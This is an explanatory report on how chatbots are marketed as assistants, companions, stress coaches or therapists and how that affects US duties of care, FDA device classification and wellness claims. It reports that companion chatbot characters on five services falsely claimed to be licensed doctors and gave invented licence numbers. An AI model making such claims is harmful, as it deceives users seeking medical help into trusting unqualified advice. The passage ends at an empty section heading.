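# Describing chatbots as companions, advisers or therapists, and the duties that follow

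## What these chatbots are and why their description matters in law

A chatbot is a computer program that converses with people in ordinary language. Most chatbots now run on a large language model, a system that learns from large amounts of text how to continue the text it is given. Companies offer chatbots as assistants, friends, romantic partners, coaches, advisers and therapists. The description a company picks helps determine whether the chatbot is a medical device, whether a statute on companion chatbots covers it, whether the advertising is misleading, and how much care a court will expect if a user comes to harm. "Provider" here means the company that offers a chatbot to the public, though some statutes use the term "operator" or "supplier" instead.

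To compare the effects of different descriptions, suppose that a provider has a chatbot with one million weekly users in the United States and can offer it as a general assistant, a companion, a stress coach or a therapist for depression. The language model is the same in all four cases.

### One model, several roles

A language model repeatedly estimates which word or piece of a word is likely to come next. *Irresponsible Counselors* (Bertina and Shakeri, 2026) points out that the model is also stateless, meaning that it retains nothing from one conversation to the next unless someone adds storage around it. Most of what makes a chatbot seem like a particular person therefore comes from outside the model. The provider writes instructions that the software places before the user's words every time, and these can set a persona with a name, a character and a manner. A database stores facts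 from earlier conversations and feeds them back in, so the chatbot appears to remember them. Some providers also train the model further on sample dialogue. The app's name, picture and advertisements do not change the model, but they shape what users think they are talking to. Turning the example chatbot from an assistant into a companion might take a page of new instructions, a memory setting and a different listing in the app store.

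For *A Life of Its Own*, Feng, Xiao and Shen (2026) inspected the code of twelve open-source projects, including four companions and four assistants. These eight shared the same underlying mechanisms, which were stored memories, timers that wake the model while the user is away, and messages that nobody asked for. They differed in their settings. The assistant GAIA takes the user's own statements as evidence and leaves out the model's guesses, whereas the companion Miru also stores the model's impressions of the user. If the user is away for an afternoon, the assistant Sentient may merge duplicate records. The companion pulse saves that afternoon as an episode in its own history, even when the model chose to rest. The researchers read the code without running it, and commercial products may work differently.

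Users can turn general-purpose models into companions themselves. Feng and colleagues interviewed ten women who had done so by adding memory files, scheduled wake-ups or other tools. Nine described the result as a romantic partner, and six had never programmed before.

Products that use the same model can differ in the software around it. The London company Limbic surrounds a general-purpose model with software that screens each message for risk, builds a narrow prompt and checks the draft reply. *Early Lessons on What It Takes* (2026), an article by the medical software consultancy Innolitics, describes a test of this layer with GPT-4, Claude, Gemini and Llama 3. Clinicians who did not know what had produced each transcript scored the sessions on a scale for rating human therapists. The bare models averaged 3.2, and the same models inside Limbic's layer averaged 4.5. These were single sessions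 with volunteers, and the scale measures how a session is conducted, not whether patients recover. Still, the software around a model can change its conduct a good deal, and a user cannot tell this from the product's label.

### Four kinds of chatbot

A general-purpose chatbot is one that a provider sells for many tasks, from writing to planning a trip. ChatGPT is the largest, with more than one billion weekly active users according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026).

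A companion chatbot is one that a provider offers as a friend, partner or confidant, or builds to sustain a relationship over many conversations. On Character.AI, for example, people talk with fictional characters. Its chief executive, Karandeep Anand, gave figures of 20 million monthly users (as of 2025) and an average of 80 minutes a day, according to The Decoder's *Character.ai keeps young people glued to their smartphones*. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the audience of some companion apps in the tens of millions. Researchers often distinguish companion chatbots from general-purpose ones only by how they are marketed. *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026), a study of five companion apps, covers products marketed for companionship and excludes ChatGPT, though it acknowledges that people use ChatGPT for companionship too.

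Wellness chatbots help with stress, sleep or mood. Their providers make only general wellness claims, which concern healthy living and do not promise to treat or diagnose a disease. Limbic has a well-being app of this kind in North America, and Innolitics reports that an analysis of the app's use covered 8,435 people. Such products are common, but few figures about them have been published. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, cites estimates of tens of thousands of apps that monitor or support mental health. Most of those on sale are consumer wellness apps that the agency has never reviewed, according to the FDA's *Generative Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* (2025), a background paper for its advisers.

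A therapy chatbot is one that a provider offers to treat, diagnose or counsel people for mental health conditions. Limbic's Unpacked, for example, telephones patients with depression or anxiety who are on Medicare, the American public insurance mainly for people over 65. Licensed clinicians supervise the twenty-minute calls, which deliver cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), a structured treatment that works on habits of thought and action. Fierce Healthcare's *Limbic selected to FDA pilot* gives the company's total as 850,000 patients, but that figure also counts its intake and scheduling tools. Unpacked operates without FDA authorisation under a pilot scheme that, as MedTech Dive explains, exempts participants from the usual requirement while they collect data. By late 2025 the FDA had authorised more than 1,200 devices with AI, none for mental health, and *The Weekly Inference*, from the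 law firm Steptoe, still reported none in 2026.

These kinds are easier to tell apart in theory than in product descriptions, and the word "companion" does not settle which kind a product belongs to. Limbic describes another of its products, Limbic Care, as a "care companion app" in its summary of *AI-enabled conversational agent increases engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy* (McFadyen, Habicht and colleagues, 2024). The same product is a "therapy support tool" in the summary of *Generative AI-Enabled Therapy Support Tool Improves Clinical Outcomes and Patient Engagement* (Habicht, Dina and colleagues, 2025), and it is certified as a medical device in the United Kingdom.

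### From ELIZA to ChatGPT

The confusion of roles is about as old as the chatbot. In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published ELIZA, a program that looked for keywords in a typed sentence and rearranged the sentence into a reply by fixed rules. The rules came in interchangeable scripts, so the same program could play different characters. The best-known script, DOCTOR, imitated a psychotherapist in the style of Carl Rogers, who turned patients' statements back to them as questions. Weizenbaum chose this role because such a therapist can keep a conversation going without knowing anything about the world. He later recalled that his secretary, who had watched him work on the program for months, asked him to leave the room while she talked to it.

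Half a century later, companies built therapy apps on a similar plan with better content. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (2026) describes how Woebot delivered CBT material in a randomised trial with young adults, and how Wysa combined conversation with structured exercises. The results were promising, though the studies varied widely in quality and in what they measured. *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (2026) contrasts such structured exercises with language models, which were not originally designed for emotional support. Woebot's staff wrote its lines in advance and could check them, whereas nobody can check beforehand everything a language model may produce. Woebot's maker closed the app in 2025.

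Replika, released in 2017, offered users a friend rather than a course of exercises. Character.AI opened to the public in 2022 and let users invent the characters. ChatGPT followed within months, and people soon used it for personal troubles as well as homework. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (2026) argues that many people come to seek support from a machine without deciding to, as when a conversation about a difficult email turns into one about a difficult boss. It cites platform reports that emotional support accounts for roughly 3% of interactions with ChatGPT and Claude. By contrast, a 2025 ranking in *Harvard Business Review*, cited by Steptoe, placed "therapy/companionship" first among the uses of generative AI. But the ranking drew on online forums, where people write more about being consoled by a chatbot than about getting its help with a spreadsheet.

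Surveys give a better idea of how many people are involved, but their figures depend on what they ask. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a February 2026 survey of 5,119 American adults. About half used chatbots, 44% used ChatGPT, and one in ten used chatbots for emotional support. The share using them for companionship was 4%, according to The Next Web (2026). Among adults under 30, one in five got emotional support from chatbots (Pew Research Center, *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*, 2026). A poll from the same weeks asked instead about mental health information or advice, and found that 16% had used chatbots for it in the past year (SSRS, *KFF Tracking Poll on Health Information and Trust*, 2026).

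*The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), from Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, gives a much larger figure, classing 27% of adult internet users as "AI companion users". But that group includes anyone who had used a chatbot for amusement or for advice on personal matters in the past six months. Only a fifth of them had turned to one when lonely, or around 5% of internet users, which is fairly close to the 4% above. Of the whole group, 83% had used ChatGPT and 8% Character.AI. These figures cover use for any purpose, so they do not prove that the personal conversations took place on ChatGPT, but they make it unlikely that a law confined to dedicated companion apps would reach most of those conversations.

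### The legal terms

A *duty of care* is the obligation to take reasonable care not to injure others. Someone who sues for negligence has to show that the defendant owed this duty, breached it and thereby caused the injury. A company's description of its chatbot matters because reasonable care depends on what harm the company could foresee, and a provider that advertises to people with depression can hardly claim that it didn't expect them to use the chatbot. *Product liability* makes the manufacturer or seller of a defective product liable for injuries the product causes. The defect may be in the product's manufacture, its design or the lack of a warning, and in some cases the injured person need not prove carelessness. In lawsuits over users' deaths, American courts have had to consider whether a chatbot is a product in this sense.

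Other rules apply before anyone is hurt. A *deceptive practice* is a statement, omission or design likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choice. The Federal Trade Commission, the national consumer protection agency, can act against one without proving that the company meant to deceive. *Intended use* is the purpose for which a provider offers a product. Regulators judge it from claims, design and the circumstances of sale. In American law, a product intended to diagnose, treat or prevent disease can be a medical device, even if it is only software.

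A *professional licence* is a state's permission to practise an occupation such as psychology, or to use its title. People earn it through training, supervised work and examinations, and a licensing board can take it away. A board cannot examine a chatbot's character or call it to a hearing, which is part of the public's objection in comments to the FDA. AGG's *Paranoid Android*, a law firm's review of 116 of these comments, includes the complaint that a chatbot cannot meet a clinician's professional obligations, such as the duty to report certain dangers. A *fiduciary duty* is stricter than a duty of care. It requires a doctor, lawyer or trustee to act loyally in the other person's interest, even when it conflicts with their own. A shop does not owe its customers this loyalty, and a software company generally does not either, even if its product talks like a confidant.

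### The same conversation under different rules

An FDA (2025) presentation on software describes three apps that are regulated differently, though all three might suggest the same breathing exercise. The first sends daily motivational tips to reduce stress and is not a device. The second offers patients with an anxiety diagnosis a "Skill of the Day" to practise when anxiety rises; the agency may treat it as a device but intends not to enforce the requirements. The third provides computerised behavioural therapy for psychiatric disorders and faces full oversight.

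The same exchange with a chatbot can fall under different laws depending on how the provider describes the product. A user tells the example chatbot that she has slept badly for weeks and sees no point in going to work, and it suggests that she write the thought down and look for evidence against it, a standard CBT exercise. If the provider sells the chatbot as a therapist for depression, the exchange looks like treatment, and both device law and the licensing laws become relevant. If the provider sells it as a stress coach, the provider can argue that the product merely encourages healthy habits. If it is sold as a companion, statutes such as California's SB 243 of October 2025 impose duties of disclosure and safety. A general assistant may fall outside all of these laws, depending on each statute's definitions, and be subject only to the general law of negligence, defective products and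 deception.

There is a reasonable case for letting a chatbot's description affect its provider's duties. A regulator can inspect a claim before anyone is harmed, which it cannot do with millions of private conversations, and a person who has been promised treatment may put off seeing a doctor. However, a provider could then reduce its duties by dropping a word from its advertising, even if people kept using the chatbot as before. The FDA concedes that the range from wellness apps to medical devices has confused users "who may not know the difference". Some respondents to the Imagining the Digital Future Center called their chatbot a therapist. Another wrote of venting suicidal feelings to AI but feeling no relationship with it. Bertina and Shakeri cite studies in which users of Replika, a companion chatbot, credited it with therapeutic value.

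Telling people plainly what the product is may help less than one would hope. Feng and colleagues interviewed ten women who had set up the timers and memory files themselves, yet still experienced their companions as making their own choices. These women knew more about the product than any disclaimer could tell them, though ten enthusiasts are a small and unusual group.

About half of American adults use chatbots and a tenth use them for emotional support, so perhaps one chatbot user in five does so. If the provider in the example calls its product a general assistant and its million weekly users are typical, roughly 200,000 of them will at some point bring it the kind of problem people take to a friend or a therapist.

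## Establishing what a chatbot is held out to be

Holding out a product or a person means presenting it, in words or by appearance, as having a certain role or qualification. Anyone who wants to know which laws apply to a chatbot must first find out what its provider holds it out to be. This means listing everything that shapes users' idea of what they are talking to, including the slogan on the home page, the app's name, the questions at sign-up, the characters on offer and the chatbot's replies.

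### What goes into the inventory

The material is easiest to collect in the order a user meets it. Advertisements come first, along with the search terms on which the provider buys them. An advertisement that appears when someone searches for "help with depression" presents the chatbot as help with depression, even if its wording never mentions illness. The app-store listing is next, including its name, subtitle, screenshots and category. The provider picks the category, and "Medical" raises different expectations from "Entertainment". Many apps then ask new users questions. A question about low mood or past diagnoses suggests that the product is for people who have them, and the answers give the provider a record of who its users are.

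The provider writes the personas on some services, while on others users write them and publish them for everyone else. Users have created more than 18 million characters on Character.AI, according to the Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026). That is too many descriptions to read, but anyone can search them. An investigator for the department searched for "psychiatry" and found a large number of characters. A provider could run the same search for every licensed profession.

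The provider's instructions to the model, called system instructions, are usually secret. A provider should still include them in its own inventory, because an instruction never to break character can lead the chatbot to contradict a notice the user saw at sign-up. An outsider has to infer the instructions by asking the chatbot whether it is a person, whether it is a therapist and whether it has a licence. Since language models vary their wording, it makes sense to ask several times, both in a new conversation and deep into a long one, and to keep dated copies of the answers. The terms of service are reviewed last, because most users who read them do so last.

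Much of this material also bears on the product's intended use, for which the FDA need not take the company's word.

### When the evidence conflicts

On Character.AI, the persona "Emilie" had the description "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient." The persona had about 45,500 interactions by April 2026, according to the complaint in which the Pennsylvania Department of State accuses the company of practising medicine unlawfully. Character.AI also shows users prominent labels warning that everything its characters write is fiction.

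Chatbots from more than one company have posed as licensed doctors. For *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI, multiple chatbots continue to pose as doctors*, White (2026) tried popular companion and role-playing chatbots, either choosing a ready-made doctor character or typing in a description to create one. White then listed symptoms and asked for a diagnosis. Characters on five services (Talkie, Janitor, Kindroid, Replika and Nomi.AI) gave a false Pennsylvania medical licence number. "Dr. Jenna", a ready-made character on Talkie with more than 37,000 "connectors", gave the number 12345. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini did not claim to be licensed under the same circumstances.

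Replika's replies show why one question is not enough. The character first said it could not give advice and recommended a healthcare provider. After the reporter told the character it was a doctor, it gave a licence number when asked. A tester who kept the default settings would have recorded only the first answer.

Replika told White that it "is not a medical triage service and has never offered itself as one". Kindroid pointed to its terms of service, which limit the product to entertainment and creative exploration. It added that a model playing a physician makes up a licence number just as it would make up a patient's history, and cannot look anything up in the state's registry. Kindroid is right about how language models work, but someone who asks a doctor for a licence number probably wants to know whether to believe the doctor. The defence is stronger for a character the user has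 just invented than for "Dr. Jenna", which was available to anyone who opened the app. An inventory should therefore record who wrote each persona and who can find it.

The Consumer Federation of America's *No license required* (2026) warns that chatbots create an "illusion of expertise" when they falsely claim qualifications. Adding a qualifier such as "unlicensed" may not dispel it. *A Comparison of Responses from Human Therapists and Large Language Model–Based Chatbots* advises against calling characters "(un)licensed therapists" at all, because the word "therapist" sets up a false expectation either way. Therapists often ask questions that draw out the client's own thinking, and neither assistant nor companion chatbots are designed for that role.

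### The example chatbot

The example chatbot can now have an inventory of its own. Its provider writes one of four store descriptions:

| Version | Description, word for word | Store category | First question at sign-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| General assistant | "Your AI assistant for everyday life. Write emails, plan trips, sort out bills and get answers to any question." | Productivity | "What would you like help with today?" |
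| Companion | "An AI friend who is always there for you. Talk about your day, share your secrets and feel less alone." | Social Networking | "What will you call your new friend?" |
| Stress coach | "Your AI coach for everyday stress. Take five minutes a day to unwind, sleep better and build healthy habits." | Health & Fitness | "How stressed have you felt this week?" |
| Therapist | "An AI therapist for depression. Proven CBT sessions, day or night, to relieve your symptoms." | Medical | "Has a doctor diagnosed you with depression?" |

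The first line of the system instructions repeats the role. The four versions are otherwise the same. They use the same language model, keep a memory from one conversation to the next, and let users rename the chatbot and write their own instructions for its character. The terms of service set a minimum age of 18, and the app asks for a date of birth but doesn't check it. The terms also contain this notice: "For information and entertainment only. Not a substitute for professional care."

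The entertainment notice fits the general assistant well enough. It directly contradicts the description of the therapist version, because people don't seek proven treatment for depression as entertainment. Experiments could partly answer whether users would act on the description or the notice.

### What a description does to users

A chatbot's role name changes what people look for in it before they use it. *When AI Gives Advice* (2025) asked 148 undergraduates to imagine messaging a chatbot about a personal problem and showed them two roles. The students wanted a "Friend/Companion" to offer warmth, humour and help in understanding their emotions. They associated a "Coach/Counselor" with guidance towards goals and with being "professional & reliable" and "trustworthy & safe". They had no actual chatbot to assess, so they were attributing reliability on the basis of the role name.

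*Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI can increase perceived trustworthiness* (Pataranutaporn, Liu and Finn, 2023) reports the best-known experiment with a working chatbot. It tested whether a single statement about a chatbot's motives would change people's experience of it. In the study, 310 people talked to a mental health companion for about half an hour. The researchers told one group that the chatbot cared about users' well-being, another that it had no motives, and a third that it would try to deceive them. Around half of each group talked to GPT-3, a large language model now several generations old, and the rest to a version of ELIZA. According to MIT News' *Is AI in the eye of the beholder?*, 88% of the first group and 79% of the second believed what they were told, but only 44% of the third group believed that the chatbot was malicious.

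The supplement to *Influencing human–AI interaction* gives the ratings on a scale from 1 to 7. With GPT-3, trust averaged 5.13 after the caring statement, 4.59 after the neutral one and 3.81 after the warning. Ratings of the mental health advice were 4.52, 3.65 and 3.58, in the same order. Compared with the neutral statement, the caring one raised advice ratings by about 0.4 of a standard deviation and perceived empathy by about 0.6, which are moderate effects for one sentence. With ELIZA, which kept repeating itself, the statements made no significant difference to any of these ratings, and trust stayed around 2 after all three.

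MIT News also reports a feedback loop, in which people who thought the chatbot caring wrote more warmly and received warmer replies. The supplement has stronger evidence for a negative loop. Among GPT-3 users who came to think the chatbot manipulative, both sides' messages grew more negative during the conversation. Among those who thought it caring, the users' messages showed no significant trend, and the chatbot's became more positive on only one of two measures. The researchers grouped users by what they believed afterwards, so an unpleasant conversation may have caused the suspicion rather than resulted from it.

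A more recent pair of experiments, reported in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute to Them* (Chen, Kim and colleagues, 2025), tested the word "companion" itself, with less uniform results. The researchers assigned 470 American adults to watch either no video or one of under five minutes that presented language models as machines, tools or companions. Participants then rated how far such models possess 40 mental capacities, on a seven-point scale. The companion video raised the average rating for emotional capacities to 2.15, against 1.62 in the other groups, and for cognitive capacities to 5.00, against 4.47. It did not raise trust, and people who saw it trusted the models' output less than those who saw the tool video (4.31 against 4.77).

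Nine months later the researchers repeated the experiment with 604 people and added a test of behaviour. Participants answered eight difficult factual questions with the help of replies from a fictitious system, some of which were wrong or contradicted themselves. The effect on beliefs appeared again, but reliance hardly changed. People gave the system's answer 76.6% of the time after the companion video and 74.4% after the tool video, a difference that could easily be chance. The machine video did help when a reply contradicted itself, as its viewers accepted such replies 57% of the time, compared with 62% across all groups. The questions were about topics such as whether one can scuba dive at a sunken city, and people may behave differently when they ask whether to stop taking an antidepressant.

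Users seem to judge a chatbot's friendliness separately from its accuracy. In *How Consistent Friendlike Conversation with AI Companions Influences Our Attitudes and Perceptions Toward AI*, 52 people rated technology as much more empathic after five days of friendly conversation with a chatbot than after a period of journaling, by 0.74 of a standard deviation. Their trust in chatbots was practically the same (a difference of 0.08). For the example chatbot, this suggests that "AI friend" would make users feel better understood without making them more likely to believe what it says. "AI therapist" might do both, but none of these experiments compared that title with "companion" on the same working chatbot, let alone among people with depression.

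Researchers have studied the contrast between "human" and "AI" more thoroughly. *Calibrating trust in generative artificial intelligence for clinical communication through Chinese medical humanism* summarises nine studies by Rubin and colleagues, in which 6,282 participants rated identical AI-written replies as more empathic and supportive when they believed a human had written them. In an experiment described in *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, AI replies made people feel more heard than human replies did overall, but lost that advantage when people thought AI had written them. When both were labelled accurately, they did equally well. Disclosing that a chatbot wrote a reply therefore reduces the reply's effect but leaves much of it intact. Disclosure may matter more to people's choices, given the finding stated in the title of *People choose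 to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*.

### Disclaimers and reminders

The evidence that a provider can use a disclaimer to lower expectations raised by its description of a chatbot is patchy. Denecke and Gabarron (2026), in *But it sounded confident*, showed 115 people, mostly in Germany, Britain and Switzerland, 15 short exchanges about complaints such as chest pain and a child's fever. Seven of the chatbot's answers carried a disclaimer. The disclaimers had no consistent effect on whether people said they would seek a second opinion, which varied by scenario. Trust depended on the advice itself, and inaccurate answers lowered it by about two points out of seven. Even so, 36% of participants judged a wrong answer about headache with disturbed vision to be accurate.

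This was a weak test of disclaimers because their wording differed between scenarios, everyone read the exchanges in the same order, and accuracy, tone and disclaimer did not vary independently. Still, *Interacting with fallible AI* reports four better-controlled experiments with similar results. Some participants were told to remain sceptical and check every piece of advice from an AI that sorted items into classes, sometimes wrongly. This instruction improved performance in only one experiment and made no difference overall. The short review in *Superhuman Game AI Disclosure* (2025) cites more favourable studies, in which disclaimers made users more cautious and prevented over-reliance. It also cites work on customer service in which people who learned that they were talking to a chatbot found it no less helpful. The five-minute machine video in Chen and colleagues' experiment may have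 worked better than a one-line warning because it explained how the system produces its text, though nobody has compared the two directly.

Attachment is even harder to influence with a notice. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) discusses research on Replika, whose app page described it as an "AI friend". Users who found emotional support and security in it still grew attached, and some considered it a friend even though they knew it was not human. *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* found the same attachment, despite the same knowledge, in online discussions.

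Some American states now require companion chatbots to remind users regularly that they are not human. The public health researcher Linnea Laestadius and the media researcher Celeste Campos-Castillo doubt that this will do much for people who deliberately sought out a chatbot. In UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*, they argue that people often confide in a chatbot because it is not human and so will not judge them or gossip. A reminder could therefore encourage people to confide more, which deepens attachment. It could also make isolated people feel more alone. In the worst case, they fear, it could feed the wish to leave this world and join the chatbot in its own, which one young person expressed in a final message before suicide. Their paper is an opinion piece and did not test reminders, so the harm remains a possibility. But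 there is also little evidence for the assumption behind the reminders, that people become attached because they forget they are talking to a chatbot.

The conversation may weaken the notice's effect. For *Generative Confidants* (2026), Volpato, Stumpf and DeBruine collected diaries, chat transcripts and interviews from 24 people who often used generative AI for emotional support. The chatbots' personalised, positive and persuasive language appeared to build trust and to discourage people from remembering that they were dealing with a machine. Memory seems to add a little to this effect. In *Tailored to you* (2026), people who had used a chatbot with memory were slightly more inclined to accept its plausible suggestions (0.17 of a standard deviation), though they did not report disclosing more about themselves. Users of the example chatbot would see its memory at work every day, after seeing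 the notice only once, in the terms.

### One chatbot, many uses

Even a description that users understand and believe does not determine how they use the product. *Digital Companionship* (Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 101 users of ChatGPT and 101 users of Replika who spent more than three hours a week with their chatbot. Participants ranked 16 roles by how well each fitted the way they treated their chatbot. In the averages below, 16 is the highest possible rank.

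| Role | ChatGPT users | Replika users |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 14.2 | 10.0 |
| Advisor | 12.9 | 10.6 |
| Health coach | 9.4 | 8.3 |
| Therapist | 8.1 | 10.1 |
| Friend | 7.2 | 13.0 |
| Partner | 2.7 | 10.0 |

ChatGPT's users ranked "assistant" first and Replika's users ranked "friend" first, in line with each product's branding. Their other rankings overlapped. Replika's users ranked "therapist" and "assistant" almost equally, ChatGPT's users placed "therapist" above "friend", and both groups put "advisor" near the top. The two groups trusted their chatbots' competence about equally (4.5 and 4.6 out of 7), but Replika's users were much more willing to confide in theirs. In interviews, people described using Replika for help with writing and ChatGPT as a confidant. Earlier studies that Manoli and colleagues cite suggest that about a fifth of ChatGPT users treat it as a social and emotional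 companion and about a tenth of Replika users turn to it for practical problems.

Some users see a single chatbot in several of these roles at once. One account in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers' reliance on companion chatbots, describes a chatbot as "A therapist, friend, partner, listener, and source of emotional care".

The respondents were heavy users who volunteered, so the rankings do not describe the average customer. A survey also cannot separate how the branding affected users from how it affected who signed up. Replika's users reported more depression in the past week than ChatGPT's, along with lower incomes and less education. If the same holds for the example chatbot, users of the companion version would report more depression than users of the general assistant, even if the advertising never mentioned it. The provider could not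 learn this from the advertising.

A provider should therefore add to the inventory an estimate of what people use the chatbot for, which software can produce by sorting a sample of conversations by topic. Outsiders have to rely on app reviews, user forums and surveys, which will show whether customers call the product their therapist but not how many do.

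## Deciding whether the chatbot is a medical device

Classifying a chatbot as a medical device changes its provider's obligations more than any other classification does. In the United States, a chatbot is fully regulated as a device only if it meets the definition of a device in the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, falls outside the exclusions Congress wrote for software, and is risky enough for the FDA to enforce the requirements.

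### The definition and the exclusion

Section 201(h) of the Act covers machines, instruments and similar articles that a company intends for diagnosing, curing, mitigating, treating or preventing disease, or for affecting the structure or any function of the body. The FDA's *Executive Summary for the Digital Health Advisory Committee Meeting* (2025), the background paper for its advisers, applies this definition to software, including generative AI. Because the definition depends on the company's intention, a chatbot sold for depression is a device even if it doesn't work. A chatbot doesn't become a device just because it happens to cheer up a depressed user.

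The words about functions of the body are broad enough that an app for better sleep would arguably be a device too. Congress addressed this in 2016 by adding section 520(o)(1)(B), which excludes software that supports a healthy lifestyle if its purpose is "unrelated" to diagnosing, treating, mitigating or preventing disease. An app that promotes regular bedtimes qualifies for this exclusion, but an app for insomnia does not, because insomnia is a diagnosis.

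Some software does not need the exclusion because it has no medical purpose. The FDA's policy on device software gives the example of an app that turns a phone into a magnifying glass. People with poor eyesight may use it, but the developer did not make it for a medical purpose.

### How the FDA works out intended use

A federal regulation, 21 CFR 801.4, bases intended use on the *objective intent* of the people legally responsible for a product's labelling, so claims, design and the circumstances of sale all count as evidence. For a chatbot, the store listing and advertisements are claims, the system instructions and sign-up questions are largely design, and the search terms chosen for advertising are a circumstance of sale.

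The regulation also allows the FDA to consider a company's knowledge that people use its product for a purpose it neither labels nor advertises. Under a proviso added in 2021, the agency will not infer a new use for an already authorised device solely from the company's knowledge that health care providers prescribe or use it for that purpose. The proviso does not cover an unauthorised chatbot that consumers use on their own. Still, the FDA has not treated knowledge as enough by itself. OpenAI knows that people talk to ChatGPT about their troubles, yet commercial chatbots remain outside the agency's purview, as MedTech Dive reported in September 2026.

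### General wellness claims

The FDA's *General Wellness* (2026), issued on 6 January, describes how the agency treats products that promote healthy living. Under this non-binding guidance, the agency's device centre will leave low-risk general wellness products alone, without examining whether they are devices. All of a product's intended uses must be wellness uses, so a single medical claim excludes it from the policy.

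One group of acceptable claims mentions no disease at all. These claims concern weight, fitness, relaxation or stress, mental acuity, self-esteem, sleep or sexual function. The guidance also lists claims that go too far, and many of them have a harmless neighbour:

| Subject | General wellness claim | Claim outside the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Mood | Promotes relaxation or manages stress | Helps treat an anxiety disorder |
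| Eating | Encourages healthy eating | Treats an eating disorder such as anorexia |
| Weight | Assists with weight loss goals | Treats or diagnoses obesity |
| Attention and thinking | Improves concentration or problem-solving | Diagnoses or treats autism with a computer game |
| Muscles | Improves muscle tone or size | Treats muscle atrophy |

In a second group of claims, the provider may name a chronic disease, but only to say that healthy choices "may help to reduce the risk of" it or "may help living well with" it. The link must also be generally accepted in medicine, as shown by peer-reviewed publications or statements from professional organisations. The FDA gives the example of software that tracks sleep, work and exercise, which "may help living well with anxiety".

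So a provider may offer to help people live well with anxiety but not to treat an anxiety disorder, though the same person might download either app. The distinction is thinner than it looks, but it has some substance. In the FDA's example, the software works on the user's routine, which may then help with the anxiety, whereas a chatbot that questions a user's anxious thoughts works on the anxiety directly, much as a therapist would. Another FDA example, software that coaches breathing and relaxation for people with migraine, is a better precedent for a chatbot. By analogy, a chatbot that teaches breathing exercises could probably use the "living well" wording, but one that delivers a course of CBT for panic attacks probably could not.

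A claim to help someone live well with anxiety also has a weaker legal footing than a claim about stress, because such help is hard to call "unrelated" to mitigating a condition. The provider may therefore depend on the FDA's policy, which the agency can change, rather than on the statutory exclusion.

The 2026 guidance adds a confusing passage about products that estimate measurements such as blood pressure. The agency lists features that disqualify a product, and the first is a reference to a specific disease. Taken literally, this would rule out the agency's own examples about anxiety, migraine and diabetes. It is more sensible to read the list as applying only to products with sensors. Even so, the other listed features, including treatment guidance and claims of being "clinical grade", would be poor choices for any wellness chatbot.

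The same passage permits a notice that a professional's evaluation may be helpful, as long as the notice does not name a condition or call the result abnormal. If the FDA applied this to chatbots, one offered as a stress coach could suggest that a user see a doctor but could not tell her that her answers pointed to depression. The more specific warning might help her more, but it would also make device regulation more likely.

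### Low risk and enforcement discretion

Under the guidance, a wellness product is low risk if it is not invasive, not implanted, and does not use technology that could endanger people unless specific regulatory controls are applied. The FDA's examples of risky products are physical, such as lasers, sunlamps and nerve stimulators, and a conversation resembles none of them. But the agency also recommends checking whether it actively regulates products of the same type, and it does regulate computerised behavioural therapy.

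Thomas Hull, a psychologist at Slingshot AI, put the industry's case to the FDA's advisers in November 2025. He presented the company's app Ash, which helps with stress and relationships, and argued that generative wellness products can remain low risk under existing policy, according to the FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025). Diana Zuckerman, president of the research organisation NCHR, replied in effect that the category is flawed because vulnerable users may move quickly from mild problems to a crisis. Her argument is stronger on this point, because the guidance assesses the product's technology, while much of a chatbot's risk depends on who is using it and in what state.

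Even when software is a device, the FDA may choose not to enforce the requirements because the risk is low, a policy called *enforcement discretion*. The agency's examples include the daily coping skill for patients with anxiety and motivational guidance for people recovering from addiction. Enforcement discretion reflects the FDA's current intentions and does not authorise the software. Vaile Wright of the American Psychological Association urged the FDA to create a public repository of cleared mental health tools, so that people could tell them apart from products under enforcement discretion.

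### What device status requires

The FDA assigns devices to three classes by risk. Class I devices carry the least risk and generally need no review before sale. Class II devices usually have to meet *special controls*, which are requirements for a particular type of device, such as clinical data or certain warnings. Class III devices carry the highest risks. Manufacturers in every class must also meet *general controls* unless a regulation exempts them. These controls require them to register their establishments, list their devices, run a quality system, and report certain injuries, malfunctions, corrections and removals.

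There are three main routes to market:

- In a *510(k)* notification, the manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale, called the predicate. The comparison covers intended use, technology and, where needed, performance.
- A *De Novo* request is for a new kind of device with low to moderate risk and no predicate.
- *Premarket approval* is for high-risk devices. The manufacturer must demonstrate safety and effectiveness independently, without leaning on a predicate.

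A chatbot that replaces the therapist has a different intended use from the computerised behavioural therapy devices that the FDA has already authorised, which supplement a patient's usual care under a clinician's supervision. Its provider therefore probably couldn't use one of those devices as a predicate for 510(k) review and would more likely need De Novo review, unless the FDA judges the risk high enough for premarket approval. Zuckerman told the advisers that 510(k) review would be inappropriate for these products and that the other two routes should require randomised trials.

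Many participants in mental health trials improve on a placebo, so the FDA expects trials to compare the device with a sham or an active alternative that resembles it in everything except the therapeutic element. This is easy with a pill, but it isn't obvious what to remove from a chatbot, because sympathetic conversation may be part of the treatment and a sham that only chats could help people too.

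The FDA authorises a device for a particular condition and population. Most authorised digital mental health devices need a prescription, and moving one to over-the-counter sale would probably require a new submission. Changes to the software can also require one. A manufacturer can avoid some of these submissions with a *predetermined change control plan*, under which the FDA agrees in advance to specified modifications and to how the manufacturer will test them. This matters for a provider that builds on someone else's language model, because the model may change without the provider planning it.

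### The committee's hypothetical chatbot

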